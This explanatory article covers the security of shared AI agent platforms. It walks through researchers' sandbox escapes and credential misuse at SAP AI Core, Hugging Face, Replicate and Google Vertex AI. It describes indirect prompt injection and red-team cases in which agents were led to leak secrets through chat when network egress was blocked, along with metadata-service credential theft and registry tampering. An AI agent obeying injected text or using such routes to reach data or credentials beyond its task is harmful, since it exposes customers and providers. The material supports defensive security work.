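# What a sandbox escape can reach in a shared AI agent platform: other customers' data, cloud credentials and the control plane

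## What a shared agent platform is made of, and what escaped code can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out through software tools, often by writing and running code. An AI agent platform is a cloud service that runs such agents for customers. Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic each offer one, as do smaller companies such as Writer. Each customer of a shared platform, or *tenant*, supplies instructions and data, and the provider usually runs many tenants' work on the same pool of its own machines.

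Agent platforms run agent-written code in a *sandbox*. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) says that in systems security the term means an environment that restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. A *sandbox escape* happens when code gains access to the machine or network outside its sandbox. How serious an escape is depends on what security engineers call the *blast radius*, which is everything an intruder can read, change or stop after taking over one component. On a shared platform, this can include the data of tenants with no connection to the agent whose code escaped.

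### One request through the platform

Suppose an employee of a retailer asks an agent why sales fell in March. The request arrives at a gateway, which checks who sent it. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min et al., 2025) describes Alibaba's version, in which the gateway is the only way in and relies on short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Behind the gateway, a loop called the *harness* sends the conversation to the model and routes the model's tool calls to the systems that execute them. Here the model replies with a short script to read the sales table and compare the months.

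On a typical platform, the script waits in a *job queue* until a scheduler finds a *host machine* with room for a sandbox to run it in. The scheduler then starts the sandbox from an image, a ready-made bundle of system files and libraries that it fetches from an *image registry*.

To read the sales table, the script must show that it has permission through a *service identity*, an account that a program, rather than a person, uses to call cloud services. Amazon calls this an "execution role" and Google calls it a "service agent". The script presents credentials, usually temporary keys, which it can often get from the *metadata service*, a local address where a cloud machine looks up facts about itself. Passwords and tokens for outside services, such as a mail account or a code repository, belong in a *secret store*.

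The output goes back to the harness, and the model either writes more code or answers the question. Meanwhile, the platform keeps a record of the run. Anthropic's service keeps an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct the whole run, according to the company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. The platform moves files and notes that the agent will need again into longer-term storage, then deletes the sandbox. On AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), each session has its own small virtual machine. AWS terminates that machine and wipes its memory when the session ends, according to its *Use isolated sessions for agents*.

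The *control plane* is the set of systems that create, schedule, configure and authorise all this work. The work itself runs in the *data plane*, which includes the sandboxes.

Platforms vary in how much of this their tenants share. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online cloud security book *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, lists four parts that AI platforms commonly share: the machines with graphics processors, the request queue, the image registry and the machines that build images. At Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, the shared queue carried customers' prompts and results. AWS also sells an option with much less sharing, described in its *Runtime Instances and capacity providers*, in which agents run on machines inside the customer's own AWS account. A buyer therefore has to ask whether each part is shared.

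| Part | Do tenants usually share it? | What an intruder may find there |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Seldom; AWS and Alibaba start one per session | The session's files, and any credentials inside |
| Host machine | Often | Other sandboxes, and the machine's own service identity |
| Metadata service | Only as far as they share the machine it serves | Temporary credentials |
| Service identity | Seldom, though one may serve several of a tenant's agents | Whatever that account may read or change |
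| Secret store | Often the service, but not the entries | Passwords and tokens for outside services |
| Image registry | Often | The software from which later sandboxes start |
| Job queue | Often | Other tenants' prompts and results in transit |
| Control plane | Nearly always | Authority over every workload it manages |

### Why the platform must assume hostile code

A conventional hosting company runs programs that its customers' engineers wrote and, ideally, reviewed. An agent platform may run a script seconds after an agent writes it, often before anyone has read it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, notes that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design. An agent that develops software has to run its code to see whether it works.

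The greater problem is that strangers can influence what the agent writes. A language model reads its instructions and other material as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a document can change what the model does next. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. NVIDIA lists code repositories, proposed code changes, the agent's own instruction files and responses from outside tools as carriers. An attacker can do this without an account on the platform by leaving text where the agent will read it.

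NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of agent assessments by the company's red team, concludes that filtering an agent's commands provides only limited defence, whether the filter is a list of permitted commands or a second model acting as judge. Everyday development work includes installing software packages, for example, and installing a package can run its author's code. A filter inside the agent application can also inspect the command that starts a program but cannot control what the program does afterwards.

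Sometimes the tenant is the attacker. Many platforms accept models or agents that customers upload, and loading such a file can run any code it contains. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* argues that this removes what is normally the hard part of an intrusion, getting code to run on the target's systems, because running customers' code is the service the platform sells. The attacker only has to find out what that code can reach.

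Providers have divided the responsibility accordingly. Piao and colleagues make Alibaba responsible for the integrity of the sandbox and the customer responsible for security inside it, including prompt injection. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes much the same division. This is reasonable, but it puts a heavy burden on the provider, because if the customer's defences against injection fail, the sandbox has to hold against code chosen by an attacker.

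### Containers, microVMs and Kubernetes

Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and restricts how much of the machine the program can see. Ordinary containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, the core software that controls memory and hardware, so a flaw in that kernel can let code in one container reach the whole machine. NVIDIA treats such flaws as a direct route to full compromise.

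A *microVM* is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine and must exploit a second flaw, in the virtualisation layer, to reach the host.

*Kubernetes* is an open-source system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a *cluster* as a control plane plus a set of worker machines, called *nodes*. Each workload on a node is a *pod*. A *cluster administrator* is an identity that can read and change everything in the cluster, which makes it the most valuable target there for an intruder.

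When several tenants share a cluster, each gets a namespace, a compartment to which the operator can attach access rules. Google Cloud points out that the tenants still share the cluster's control plane. The Kubernetes project often uses the term "hard" multi-tenancy when tenants do not trust each other and need strong isolation. Agent platforms that accept strangers' code belong in that category.

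### What the metadata service is for

A cloud machine usually starts as a copy of a generic image, so it has to get its own details from the metadata service. These include its name, network settings, region and, if the owner has attached a service identity, temporary credentials for that identity.

Without a metadata service, developers had to write long-lived keys into their programs or distribute them to each machine, and keys in those places leak. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a metadata service gives software on the machine temporary keys, which the cloud provider replaces frequently. Programmers don't have to manage this process, because AWS's standard programming libraries request the keys automatically. Google's machines also query their metadata server without additional authorisation, according to Google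 Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*.

The metadata service is reachable only from the machine itself, and it treats requests from there as legitimate. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* says that neither authentication nor cryptography protects the data, and that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view it. Later versions add a handshake that blocks many requests relayed from outside, but software on the machine can complete the handshake.

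The assumption is mostly sound for a company that runs only its own program on a machine. On an agent platform, however, the software requesting credentials may be a script that a model has just written, influenced by a stranger's web page. A microVM does not solve this problem if it has its own metadata service. AWS warns AgentCore customers that any code inside the microVM can obtain the execution role's credentials, and advises them to choose that role's permissions carefully.

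The credentials the code can get also depend on which metadata service it can reach. Credentials from a service set up for one session carry the permissions that the customer chose for the agent. If the sandbox can reach the host machine's metadata service, the code may obtain the host's identity, which on a shared platform belongs to the provider.

### Four levels of reach

What hostile code can touch falls into four levels: the session itself, the same customer's wider account, other customers, and the provider's own systems.

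An intruder confined to one session gets the files, conversation and tools of that run. Each AgentCore microVM, for example, contains a small server that manages the session's life cycle and storage. AWS says code that misuses this server can disrupt the session or open a command shell within it, but cannot affect other sessions. That may still be serious if the session contains a confidential contract.

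The rest of the customer's account is within reach when the agent's service identity has more permissions than the task needs. *Double Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a malicious test agent that researchers deployed on Google's Vertex AI platform. The test agent obtained the credentials of the service agent that Google had attached by default, and the researchers could use them to read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

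A shared platform is supposed to prevent attackers from reaching other customers. In July 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Writer, which sells generative AI to businesses. According to The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (2026), the flaw could have let an outsider with no access take over any organisation on the platform. It has since been patched.

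In Unit 42's Vertex AI experiment, the same service agent's credentials also let the researchers download container images from Google's own private registries, including images at the core of the service that runs the agents.

An intruder does not have to pass through these levels in order. Unit 42 went from a customer's account to Google's registries without touching another customer. The credentials it used gave read access to the images there. Had they also allowed changes, the damage could have spread to every tenant whose agents started from those images. The researchers raised this possibility with Google, which confirmed that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production images. One step can also open several levels at once. On SAP's AI Core platform, researchers who became cluster administrator of a shared cluster could read the cloud credentials of every tenant.

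### Escapes, misused credentials and faulty permission checks

Unit 42's test agent did not need a sandbox escape, so the term does not fit all such incidents. Three different events can extend an intruder's reach, and a fix for one may do nothing about the others.

In a sandbox escape, the confinement itself fails. Code exploits a weakness, such as a kernel flaw or a careless setting that exposes part of the host, and gets onto a machine or network where it should not be. The remedy is to strengthen the boundary or leave less of value where escaped code can reach it.

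Misusing credentials requires no such failure. The platform or the customer put the credentials within the sandbox's reach so that the agent could do its job, and hostile code uses them for something else. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of its agent service in which the harness, the credentials and the model's generated code shared one container. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment, and could then have used the tokens there to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing what the tokens could do, but judged that this would depend on guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. It moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead.

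Blocking the network does not fully solve this problem either. NVIDIA's red team encountered agents whose *egress control*, the rules on which outside addresses a sandbox may contact, stopped the testers from sending stolen secrets out directly. The testers instead got the agents to reveal several of the secrets in the chat window.

A faulty permission check lies outside the sandbox, in the part of the platform that decides who may do what. GitHub's *GHSA-47WQ-CJ9Q-WPMP* (2026) describes such a flaw in Paperclip, software that manages AI agents for several companies at once. The functions that managed agents' access keys checked that the caller had a certain kind of account, but not that the caller belonged to the company that owned the agent. A user at one company could therefore create a working key for another company's agent. The attack did not require running hostile code in a sandbox,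 so even the strongest virtual machine would not have prevented it.

Customers can make this kind of mistake too, because AWS does not enforce the link between a session and its user. The customer's software must track which session belongs to whom. If it mixes up two users, one of them can end up in the other's session even though every microVM works as designed.

One incident can also combine these events. Code that escapes onto a host machine may be able to use the credentials of that machine's service identity. Because those credentials are genuine, the provider's other systems would probably accept them from the intruder.

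## SAP AI Core, Hugging Face and Replicate, 2024: customers' code in shared clusters

In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published studies of three services that ran customers' AI models and jobs on shared machines: Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets; Replicate; and AI Core, which belongs to the German business software company SAP. The researchers acted as customers, who uploaded models, training jobs and small applications rather than agents. Agent platforms now have the same security problem.

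At each service, Wiz's researchers acted as an ordinary customer, ran code that any customer was allowed to run, and looked for anything it could reach but should not have. All three companies cooperated with them. Hugging Face describes the research on its platform as joint work. The public accounts of the Replicate and SAP research describe coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report flaws privately and publish only after the company has fixed them. Those accounts describe cooperation after Wiz reported the flaws but mention no prior permission.

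### SAP AI Core: internal services open to any caller

Companies use AI Core to train and run models on their own business data. To fetch that data, the platform holds keys to its customers' accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and SAP's own database service. Wiz's *SAPwned* investigates whether one customer could obtain another's keys.

The researchers submitted a normal job. An AI Core customer supplies a file describing a workflow's steps, and the platform starts a pod that runs the customer's code to carry them out.

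At first, that code could do little from inside the pod. SAP ran the open-source proxy Istio beside the customer's container to control its network traffic. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* compares the proxy to a firewall between tenants and the rest of the internal network. A second control inspected the configuration of each new pod and rejected dangerous requests, such as running as root, the user with full access to a system.

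This second control still allowed two settings that together gave the researchers' code the proxy's access token and exemption from the traffic rules. The researchers could then use their code to explore the internal network, where several services responded to any caller.

| What the researchers reached | What they needed | What it held |
|---|---|---|
| Log store (Grafana Loki) | Network access | Its own configuration, including Amazon keys to a bucket of logs from AI Core services and customers' pods |
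| Six shared file systems (Amazon Elastic File System) | Network access | Customers' code and training datasets, in folders labelled by customer number |
| Software installer (Tiller) | Network access | Credentials to read and change SAP's internal container images and software builds, and the power to install programs on the cluster |
| The cluster itself | Administrator rights, obtained through the installer | Tenants' pods and secrets, and an SAP key to a further image registry at Google |

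The file shares took the least effort to access. Wiz notes that shares of this type often keep a default setting that lets anyone who can reach them over the network read and edit the files. SAP's shares had that setting, so the researchers could browse other customers' folders with ordinary open-source tools.

The installer, Tiller, exposed more because it was part of the control plane. It is the server component of an old version of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters, and by default it requires no authentication. Starting from one customer's training job, the researchers had Tiller install their own package, which started a pod with a cluster administrator's rights. This gave them control of the system that ran every customer's jobs.

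The researchers listed the contents of the shares and confirmed that they could open them, so other tenants' training data was exposed. When they tested access to cloud keys, they retrieved only their own AI Core account's secrets. These were for an Amazon account, an SAP database account and an account at Docker Hub, a public image registry, and the researchers' administrator rights let them read all of them in plain text. They could very likely have retrieved other customers' secrets in the same way, because a cluster administrator's permissions cover every tenant.

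The keys they retrieved could also give access to systems outside AI Core. With a customer's Amazon key, an attacker could have entered the customer's own cloud account, as far as the key's permissions allowed. SAP did not run that account and could not have repaired any damage there.

The researchers confirmed that the key to the Google registry allowed both reading and writing, and found similar rights in the credentials for SAP's internal registry. *SAPwned* says an attacker could have used this access to compromise SAP's software supply by planting code in images that AI Core later ran. It does not report that the researchers altered an image.

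Wiz argues that stronger protection of the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. That would have required SAP to protect all of them. A password on the installer would have stopped the researchers from becoming cluster administrator by that route, but the file shares would still have exposed other customers' datasets. Only the network barrier protected the services that lacked passwords, so an intruder who got past it had several ways to proceed.

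Wiz also blames the way providers use Kubernetes. A managed service needs to keep its control software separate from customers' workloads, but in a Kubernetes cluster the two often share machines, identities and a network divided only by software. At SAP, a mistake in that software's rules was enough to let a customer's pod connect to the installer.

### Hugging Face: a machine's identity and a shared registry

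Hugging Face lets visitors try many of the models on its site by running them on its own infrastructure. Wiz studied this feature together with a managed version for production use, then looked separately at Spaces, which hosts small AI applications.

Many of the models were in pickle format, a Python file type that can run hidden code when a program loads it. Hugging Face scanned uploaded files for such code and labelled the suspicious ones, but it would run them anyway because much of the AI community still used the format. The scan warned people who might download a model but did not protect Hugging Face's own machines.

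The researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, so that loading it would run their code. They uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction. Their code ran in a pod on a cluster that used Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

From this pod, the code could reach the node's metadata service and obtain temporary credentials for the node's service identity. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a node uses those credentials both to access cloud services and to identify itself to the cluster, so the researchers could exchange them for a Kubernetes token and act as the node. The exchange required a piece of information that they could get because the identity had default permission to look up details of Hugging Face's other machines.

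Using the node's identity, Wiz's researchers could list the pods in the cluster and read the secrets attached to their own pod. Wiz describes unblocked access to the metadata service as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default. It had built a public training exercise around the same weakness before it tested Hugging Face.

Wiz calls its methods container escape techniques, but the steps it published for this part of the work depend on credentials rather than a flaw in the container. Wiz recommended that providers use version 2 of Amazon's metadata service with a hop limit, which keeps the service's replies from reaching a pod.

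The evidence here is thinner than at SAP. The researchers showed that they could use a customer's model to obtain a node's identity, which gave them secrets for moving through the cluster. They concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. That is plausible in a cluster that served many customers, but the published steps do not include opening another customer's model.

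The image registry was exposed through a different product, Spaces, and the node's identity played no part. To publish an application on Spaces, a user supplies a file of build instructions. Hugging Face builds a container image from the file and later runs it. The researchers tested both stages. They made little progress with the running application, which was in a restrictive, well-isolated environment, but got further at the build stage.

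During the build, the researchers' code shared a network with the internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished images. Builds needed that connection to store their own images, but the registry also held other customers' images, and Hugging Face had not limited each build to its own. The researchers could download or replace any image there.

An intruder with write access to a registry can reach other tenants indirectly, by replacing a customer's image and waiting for the platform to start it. The planted code then runs inside the victim's sandbox, with whatever data and keys the victim's application normally receives. A strong sandbox around each application does not prevent this, because the platform itself loads the code into the sandbox.

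Wiz wrote in its short record of the incident that an attacker could "theoretically" have carried out such an attack on Hugging Face's customers. The researchers had established that they had permission to overwrite images, and inferred from this that the attack was possible. They advised requiring authentication even for registries that only internal systems can reach, and restricting what each caller may do there.

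Wiz has since given registries more prominence. In the conference talk *Push-Pull-Pwn*, Ben-Sasson (2026), one of the researchers, lists SAP and Hugging Face alongside Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud and Azure. He points out that production systems, test systems and developers' own computers may all fetch images from the same registry. An intruder can therefore get from a customer's environment to an engineer's laptop. He says the researchers placed their own code in images in several of these engagements. His account is evidence that the danger Wiz had described as theoretical at Hugging Face can arise in practice, but it does not establish that anyone attacked Hugging Face's customers this way.

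### Replicate: one queue for many customers

Replicate's customers use Cog, a tool the company developed, to package a model and the software it needs into a container, which Replicate runs on request. For *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz researchers built a container with hostile code in it, uploaded it and ran it through Replicate's normal interface.

The researchers had root inside this container, but two of Replicate's precautions limited what they could do with it. The pod had no special privileges on its node, so they had no easy way onto the machine. It also had no service identity for the cluster, so they could not send commands to the Kubernetes control plane. From this container, they could not use the routes that had worked at SAP and Hugging Face, which relied on an administrator's rights or a node's token.

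Replicate had designed its system so that a customer's model never communicated directly with the rest of the platform. A trusted program called "director" received requests from the platform and passed them to the model. The weakness was that director's container ran in the same Kubernetes pod as the model's. Containers in a pod share a network by default, and the model's container had permission to inspect traffic on it. The researchers could therefore read director's communications, which Replicate had not encrypted.

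Those communications led to a Redis database, which Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests and responses. The database required a password, which the researchers did not find. But director had already logged in, and its connection stayed open. The researchers inserted their own commands into that connection, and the database accepted them as director's.

An entry in the queue contained the customer's prompt, the name of the requested model, some information about the user and an address to which the platform would send updates. To prove that they could interfere with another customer without harming one, the researchers chose a request from a second account of their own. They altered its entry so that the platform sent updates to a server they controlled. The server received the prompt and then the model's answer, and the researchers showed that they could also change the answer.

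This is a convincing test of the boundary between customers, because there was no reason for the platform to treat Wiz's second account differently from a stranger's. Wiz also says that the flaw would have exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. The researchers base this on their conclusion, from examining the database, that the queue was shared. They also say that an attacker could have queried customers' private models, but the test they describe concerned requests and answers passing through the queue.

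Altered answers may be worse for a customer than stolen ones. A business that uses a model to sort applications or check documents may act on each result automatically. An intruder with access to the queue could change those results without altering the model or the customer's software or account, so the customer would have little reason to look for a fault at Replicate.

Replicate confirmed the technical account. Its *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, says an attack was possible only if the model had raw access to the network it shared with director and director's traffic was unencrypted. Both were true when Wiz reported the vulnerability.

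Replicate explained that it already knew it should encrypt the internal traffic, but had put the work off because it believed that network isolation between the containers gave it time. It had missed the fact that the two containers shared a network, so the isolation it was relying on did not exist.

### What happened to customers' data

Wiz says of its SAP research that "no customer data was compromised", and uses the same words about Replicate. But in August 2024, Ben-Sasson told a reporter about the three studies, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code", according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

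The two statements can both be true if "compromised" means someone stole or misused the data, and "accessed" means the researchers could reach it. The SAP study fits that reading, as the researchers took only their own account's secrets as proof. But they saw at least the names of files in other customers' folders, so it would be wrong to tell an AI Core customer that nobody outside SAP had seen anything.

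Replicate found no evidence of exploitation, and no sign that anyone other than the Wiz researchers knew of the weakness, according to nickstenning and colleagues. This is only partly reassuring. An intruder who changed queue entries might have left traces, but one who only listened to unencrypted traffic from inside a container would probably have left very few.

Wiz also has a commercial interest in such findings, since it sells products meant to detect them. Hugging Face had recently started using those products when the two companies published their accounts. But Wiz is not the only source for the central facts. Replicate described its own mistake in detail, and Hugging Face acknowledged that the researchers had found "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments". The detailed account of the SAP case comes from Wiz.

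### Repairs, and a second visit to Replicate's queue

Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024, and SAP needed two attempts to fix the problems. On 16 February, SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the secrets that the vulnerability had exposed. Twelve days later, the researchers bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed all the reported vulnerabilities by 15 May, and Wiz published its findings in July. The timeline does not include how SAP changed the internal services, so an outsider cannot tell whether each service now authenticates its callers or SAP mainly strengthened the barrier in front of them.

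Customers had nothing to install, because SAP made all the changes on its own systems. *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services*, by the SAP security company Onapsis, adds that SAP did not need to issue a formal security note, so a customer who follows only those notes could have missed the episode. AI Core remains in service. SAP's training material, in *Is My Data Shared with Others?*, tells customers that their data stays isolated within their tenant. That describes how SAP intends the service to handle data, but as the file shares showed in 2024, a provider's network may not enforce such a policy.

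Replicate began by working on encryption, which takes time to introduce across a running platform. Wiz then suggested removing the model containers' privileged access to the network, which was enough on its own to block the attack. Replicate did so on 2 February 2024, less than a day after the suggestion and just over two weeks after the original report. Since 20 February, it has also encrypted all internal traffic from the pods that run models.

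The queue still served many customers, and the researchers later reached it again by another route. In September 2024 Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which containers commonly use to access graphics processors. The flaw let anyone who controlled a container's image access the host machine's files. This was a sandbox escape in the strict sense, and it affected many AI providers.

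*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a later attack on Replicate. The researchers uploaded another hostile container, escaped to the node and found a password there for the central Redis database. The February 2024 repairs had protected the connection between the director and the queue, but they did not stop an intruder who could read the password from the machine and log in. As long as one queue carries many customers' requests, a credential with full access to the queue exposes all of those customers' data, wherever the platform keeps that credential.

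The same flaw led to very different results elsewhere. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a 2025 talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, compares Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. The impact at one provider was minor. At another, the researchers moved further into the network and set off the defenders' alarms, and at the third they took over the whole service. DigitalOcean was evidently the third, because the node there held powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, with access to customers' secrets, source code and models. Every attack began with a standard customer workload and the same broken boundary, so the difference must have come from what each provider had left within reach beyond that boundary.

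Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. He seems right, but the main attack routes in Wiz's three original studies are weaker evidence for this than the toolkit flaw, in which the container itself failed. Those routes ran through an internal network, a metadata service, a build registry and a shared connection. Most of them would have stayed open if the providers had replaced their containers with virtual machines that had the same access.

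All the affected companies worked with the researchers on fixes, and NVIDIA patched the toolkit twice because its first patch was incomplete. Replicate has since changed hands. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, announced in November 2025 that it had agreed to buy Replicate, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cloudflare would move Replicate's platform onto its own infrastructure. Findings about the old clusters are therefore weak evidence of how the service separates its customers after such a move.

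Hugging Face said in April 2024 that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and had divided up and strengthened the infrastructure where models run. It chose what it calls a "middle ground" of scanning, warnings and its own safer format, Safetensors, rather than banning pickle files, which would have cut off many legitimate users. The sandbox still has to contain whatever the scanners miss. The company has since added to the scanning, and VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, announced a collaboration in which its tools examine files on the site.

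The following month, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to its Spaces platform in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024). It suspected that the intruder had obtained some of the secrets that users store there for their applications. The company revoked some of the access tokens among those secrets and notified their owners. It also abolished organisation-wide tokens, which had made it harder to trace who did what, moved the secrets to a dedicated key management service, and informed the police and data protection authorities. Hugging Face did not say how the intruder got in, so there is no basis for connecting the incident to the registry or the metadata service that Wiz had examined. In a more extensive intrusion two years later, an attacker used a malicious dataset to take control of one processing worker and from there gained access to several internal clusters, according to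 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

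## Google Vertex AI and Dialogflow CX, 2026: the default service identity

In the 2024 cases, customers' code got further than it should have because a network, machine or registry was open to it. Research on Google's agent services in 2026 found a simpler route, in which an agent used the identity Google gave it by default. A separate study of Dialogflow CX, Google's chatbot service, found that one customer's agents shared one environment for running code, so anyone who could edit one agent could take over others.

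The first findings concern Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models and agents. Google has since renamed it the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Agent Engine, the part that runs agents, is now called Agent Runtime. The research uses the old names.

### How Google runs a customer's agent

Google Cloud groups a customer's resources, such as storage buckets and databases, into projects, along with the rules on who may use them. When the customer deploys an agent on Vertex AI, the deployment also uses projects that belong to Google. Unit 42 describes a "producer" project, where Google hosts the underlying service, and a "tenant" project, which Google manages and reserves for one deployed agent. The agent runs in the tenant project, outside the customer's own.

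A developer typically writes the agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and defines its tools as Python functions. Google's software packages this code, builds a container for it and runs it. But the agent usually works with data in the customer's project. For example, an agent that explains a fall in a retailer's sales has to read the retailer's sales files.

The service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages, makes this possible. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents run under this shared identity unless the customer chooses another. The retailer's sales and recruitment agents would therefore have the same permissions, even though they need different files.

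At the time of Unit 42's study, the service agent had permissions in Google's projects as well as the customer's, and the customer could not control its permissions in Google's projects.

### What Unit 42's test agent could read

In a study published in March 2026, Unit 42 gave its test agent a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service whenever someone called the agent. The reply contained the service agent's credentials, the name of the project hosting the agent and a list of the Google services the credentials were valid for.

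None of this required a sandbox escape. When Unit 42 says the credentials "effectively broke isolation", it means the separation that permissions were supposed to maintain between the agent and the rest of the customer's project.

The service agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. None of the storage permissions that Unit 42 names allows changes, so the direct danger was data theft. How much an intruder could steal depended on what the customer kept in that project. If the retailer kept payroll records in the same project as its sales data, an agent meant to read only the sales data could read both.

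The credentials' OAuth scopes, which determine the services a token can be used with, also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Customers could not edit these scopes on Agent Engine. The researchers still could not have read anyone's mail, because the service agent also needed specific permission, which Google does not grant by default. Unit 42 calls the broad scopes a latent risk, which seems fair, since they left the permission requirement as the only barrier.

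The researchers found the names of Google's private registries in their own deployment's logs. Google refused access to an ordinary customer account but accepted the service agent's credentials. With these, the researchers could download the images they already knew about and list the contents of restricted registries, which revealed many more images. Unit 42 argues that an attacker could study the images for further vulnerabilities and use the listings to map Google's internal software supply. It does not report finding other customers' data in the registries.

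The tenant project's storage contained the agent's packaged code, a list of the libraries it needed and the instructions for building its container. Those instructions included the names of several internal Google projects and buckets. The researchers tried to open one restricted bucket, but Google denied them access. The names might still help an intruder who later obtained better credentials.

Unit 42 also noticed that Google stored the agent's code in pickle, the file format that had caused problems at Hugging Face. Anyone who could alter that file might be able to run code in the agent's environment and keep a hidden way back in. The researchers did not test this.

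| Level of reach | What the researchers obtained | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The session | The credentials available to the agent's code | Nothing relevant, since they had written the agent |
| The same customer's wider account | Every file in the project's storage buckets | Mail, calendars and documents, for which the service agent had no permission by default |
| Other customers | Nothing | Any way to plant code in shared images, which Google says its controls prevent |
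| The provider's own systems | Restricted container images, and deployment files in the tenant project | The contents of a restricted Google bucket |

The evidence is strongest for the customer's account and Google's registries, where Unit 42's researchers read or downloaded the material themselves. For other customers, the evidence is Google's assurance about its shared images, which the researchers accepted without describing a test of their own.

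Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work, but this does not establish that agents can no longer obtain the credentials. In mid-2026, Google's setup guide still included a small agent that looks up a project number from the metadata service, so agent code could evidently still reach that service. Unit 42 does not say whether Google withdrew the service agent's access to the registries.

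### How users with few permissions could take over the identity

Unit 42's test began with someone deploying a malicious agent. A company might do this by installing an agent that a stranger had shared online, which Unit 42 considers a serious danger. But if only senior administrators could put code into an agent, the attack would add little to the risk from insiders, because those administrators can often read the project's data anyway.

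*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) had addressed this point two months earlier. Shparaga and Hasson work for XM Cyber, which sells tools for finding routes an attacker could take through a network. They described two ways a user with few permissions could take over a service agent with many. Both are examples of a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with little authority can induce to use its greater authority on their behalf.

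The first way required permission to update an existing agent on Agent Engine. The researchers added hostile code to a currency conversion tool. The code ran the next time someone used the tool, and the researchers used it to obtain the service agent's credentials. They needed no prior access to the project's storage, but could then read all of it.

They also found permissions that Unit 42's account does not discuss. The service agent could read users' chat sessions and had full access to agents' memories, the notes that agents keep for later conversations. Shparaga and Hasson's list includes permissions to change both sessions and memories, but not storage. An intruder could therefore copy confidential conversations and, by altering an agent's memories, might also influence what it later did for its users, although the researchers do not report trying this.

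The second way involved Ray, an open-source library for spreading AI work over many machines. When a customer set up a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, Google attached another default identity, the Custom Code Service Agent, to the machine that controlled the cluster. Google's web console offered a command shell with root access to that machine. Shparaga and Hasson found that a user needed only two permissions to open it, both included in the standard "Vertex AI Viewer" role.

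From the shell, a viewer could obtain the service agent's credentials and use them to read and write data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The service agent's role also included permission to issue credentials for other accounts, which would have let an intruder move on to them, but the token's scopes blocked those operations. Scopes therefore limited the attack on Ray, whereas Unit 42 criticised those on Agent Engine for being too broad.

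Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers not to wait for a fix and to restrict who could update agents or view Ray clusters.

Google's answer is easier to accept for Agent Engine than for Ray. Anyone allowed to update an agent can supply the code it runs, and code normally runs with the permissions of its attached identity. Customers can reasonably be expected to treat the right to update an agent as a powerful permission, provided Google explains this clearly. But with Ray, an administrator who gives a colleague a role called "Viewer" would not expect the colleague to be able to change the company's data.

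The arrangement was also known before these studies. In 2024, Unit 42 described a privilege escalation flaw in Vertex AI involving customers' custom jobs, which ran in a Google tenant project under a service agent's identity.

### What the default grants now

In August 2026, Google's setup guide still listed the Reasoning Engine Service Agent as the default identity for any agent whose developer did not choose another. The guide describes the account's role only as including "the default permissions required for deployed agents" and refers readers to a separate reference for the list. Neither group of researchers reports that Google has removed the permission to read storage. Customers would need to check that reference to see whether the role covers every bucket in the project, because this isn't clear from the role's name.

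Google now offers two alternatives, and recommends the newer one, called agent identity.

| Identity | Which agents use it | What it can do at first |
|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | All agents in the project for which the customer has made no other choice | In the 2026 studies, read all of the project's storage and users' chat sessions, and change agents' memories |
| Custom service account | Any agents to which the customer assigns it | Whatever the customer grants |
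| Agent identity | One agent | Write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes |

With agent identity, the retailer's sales agent would start with no access to the company's files. An administrator would then grant it access to the sales data, without giving the recruitment agent the same access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that developers have to request this identity when they create the agent.

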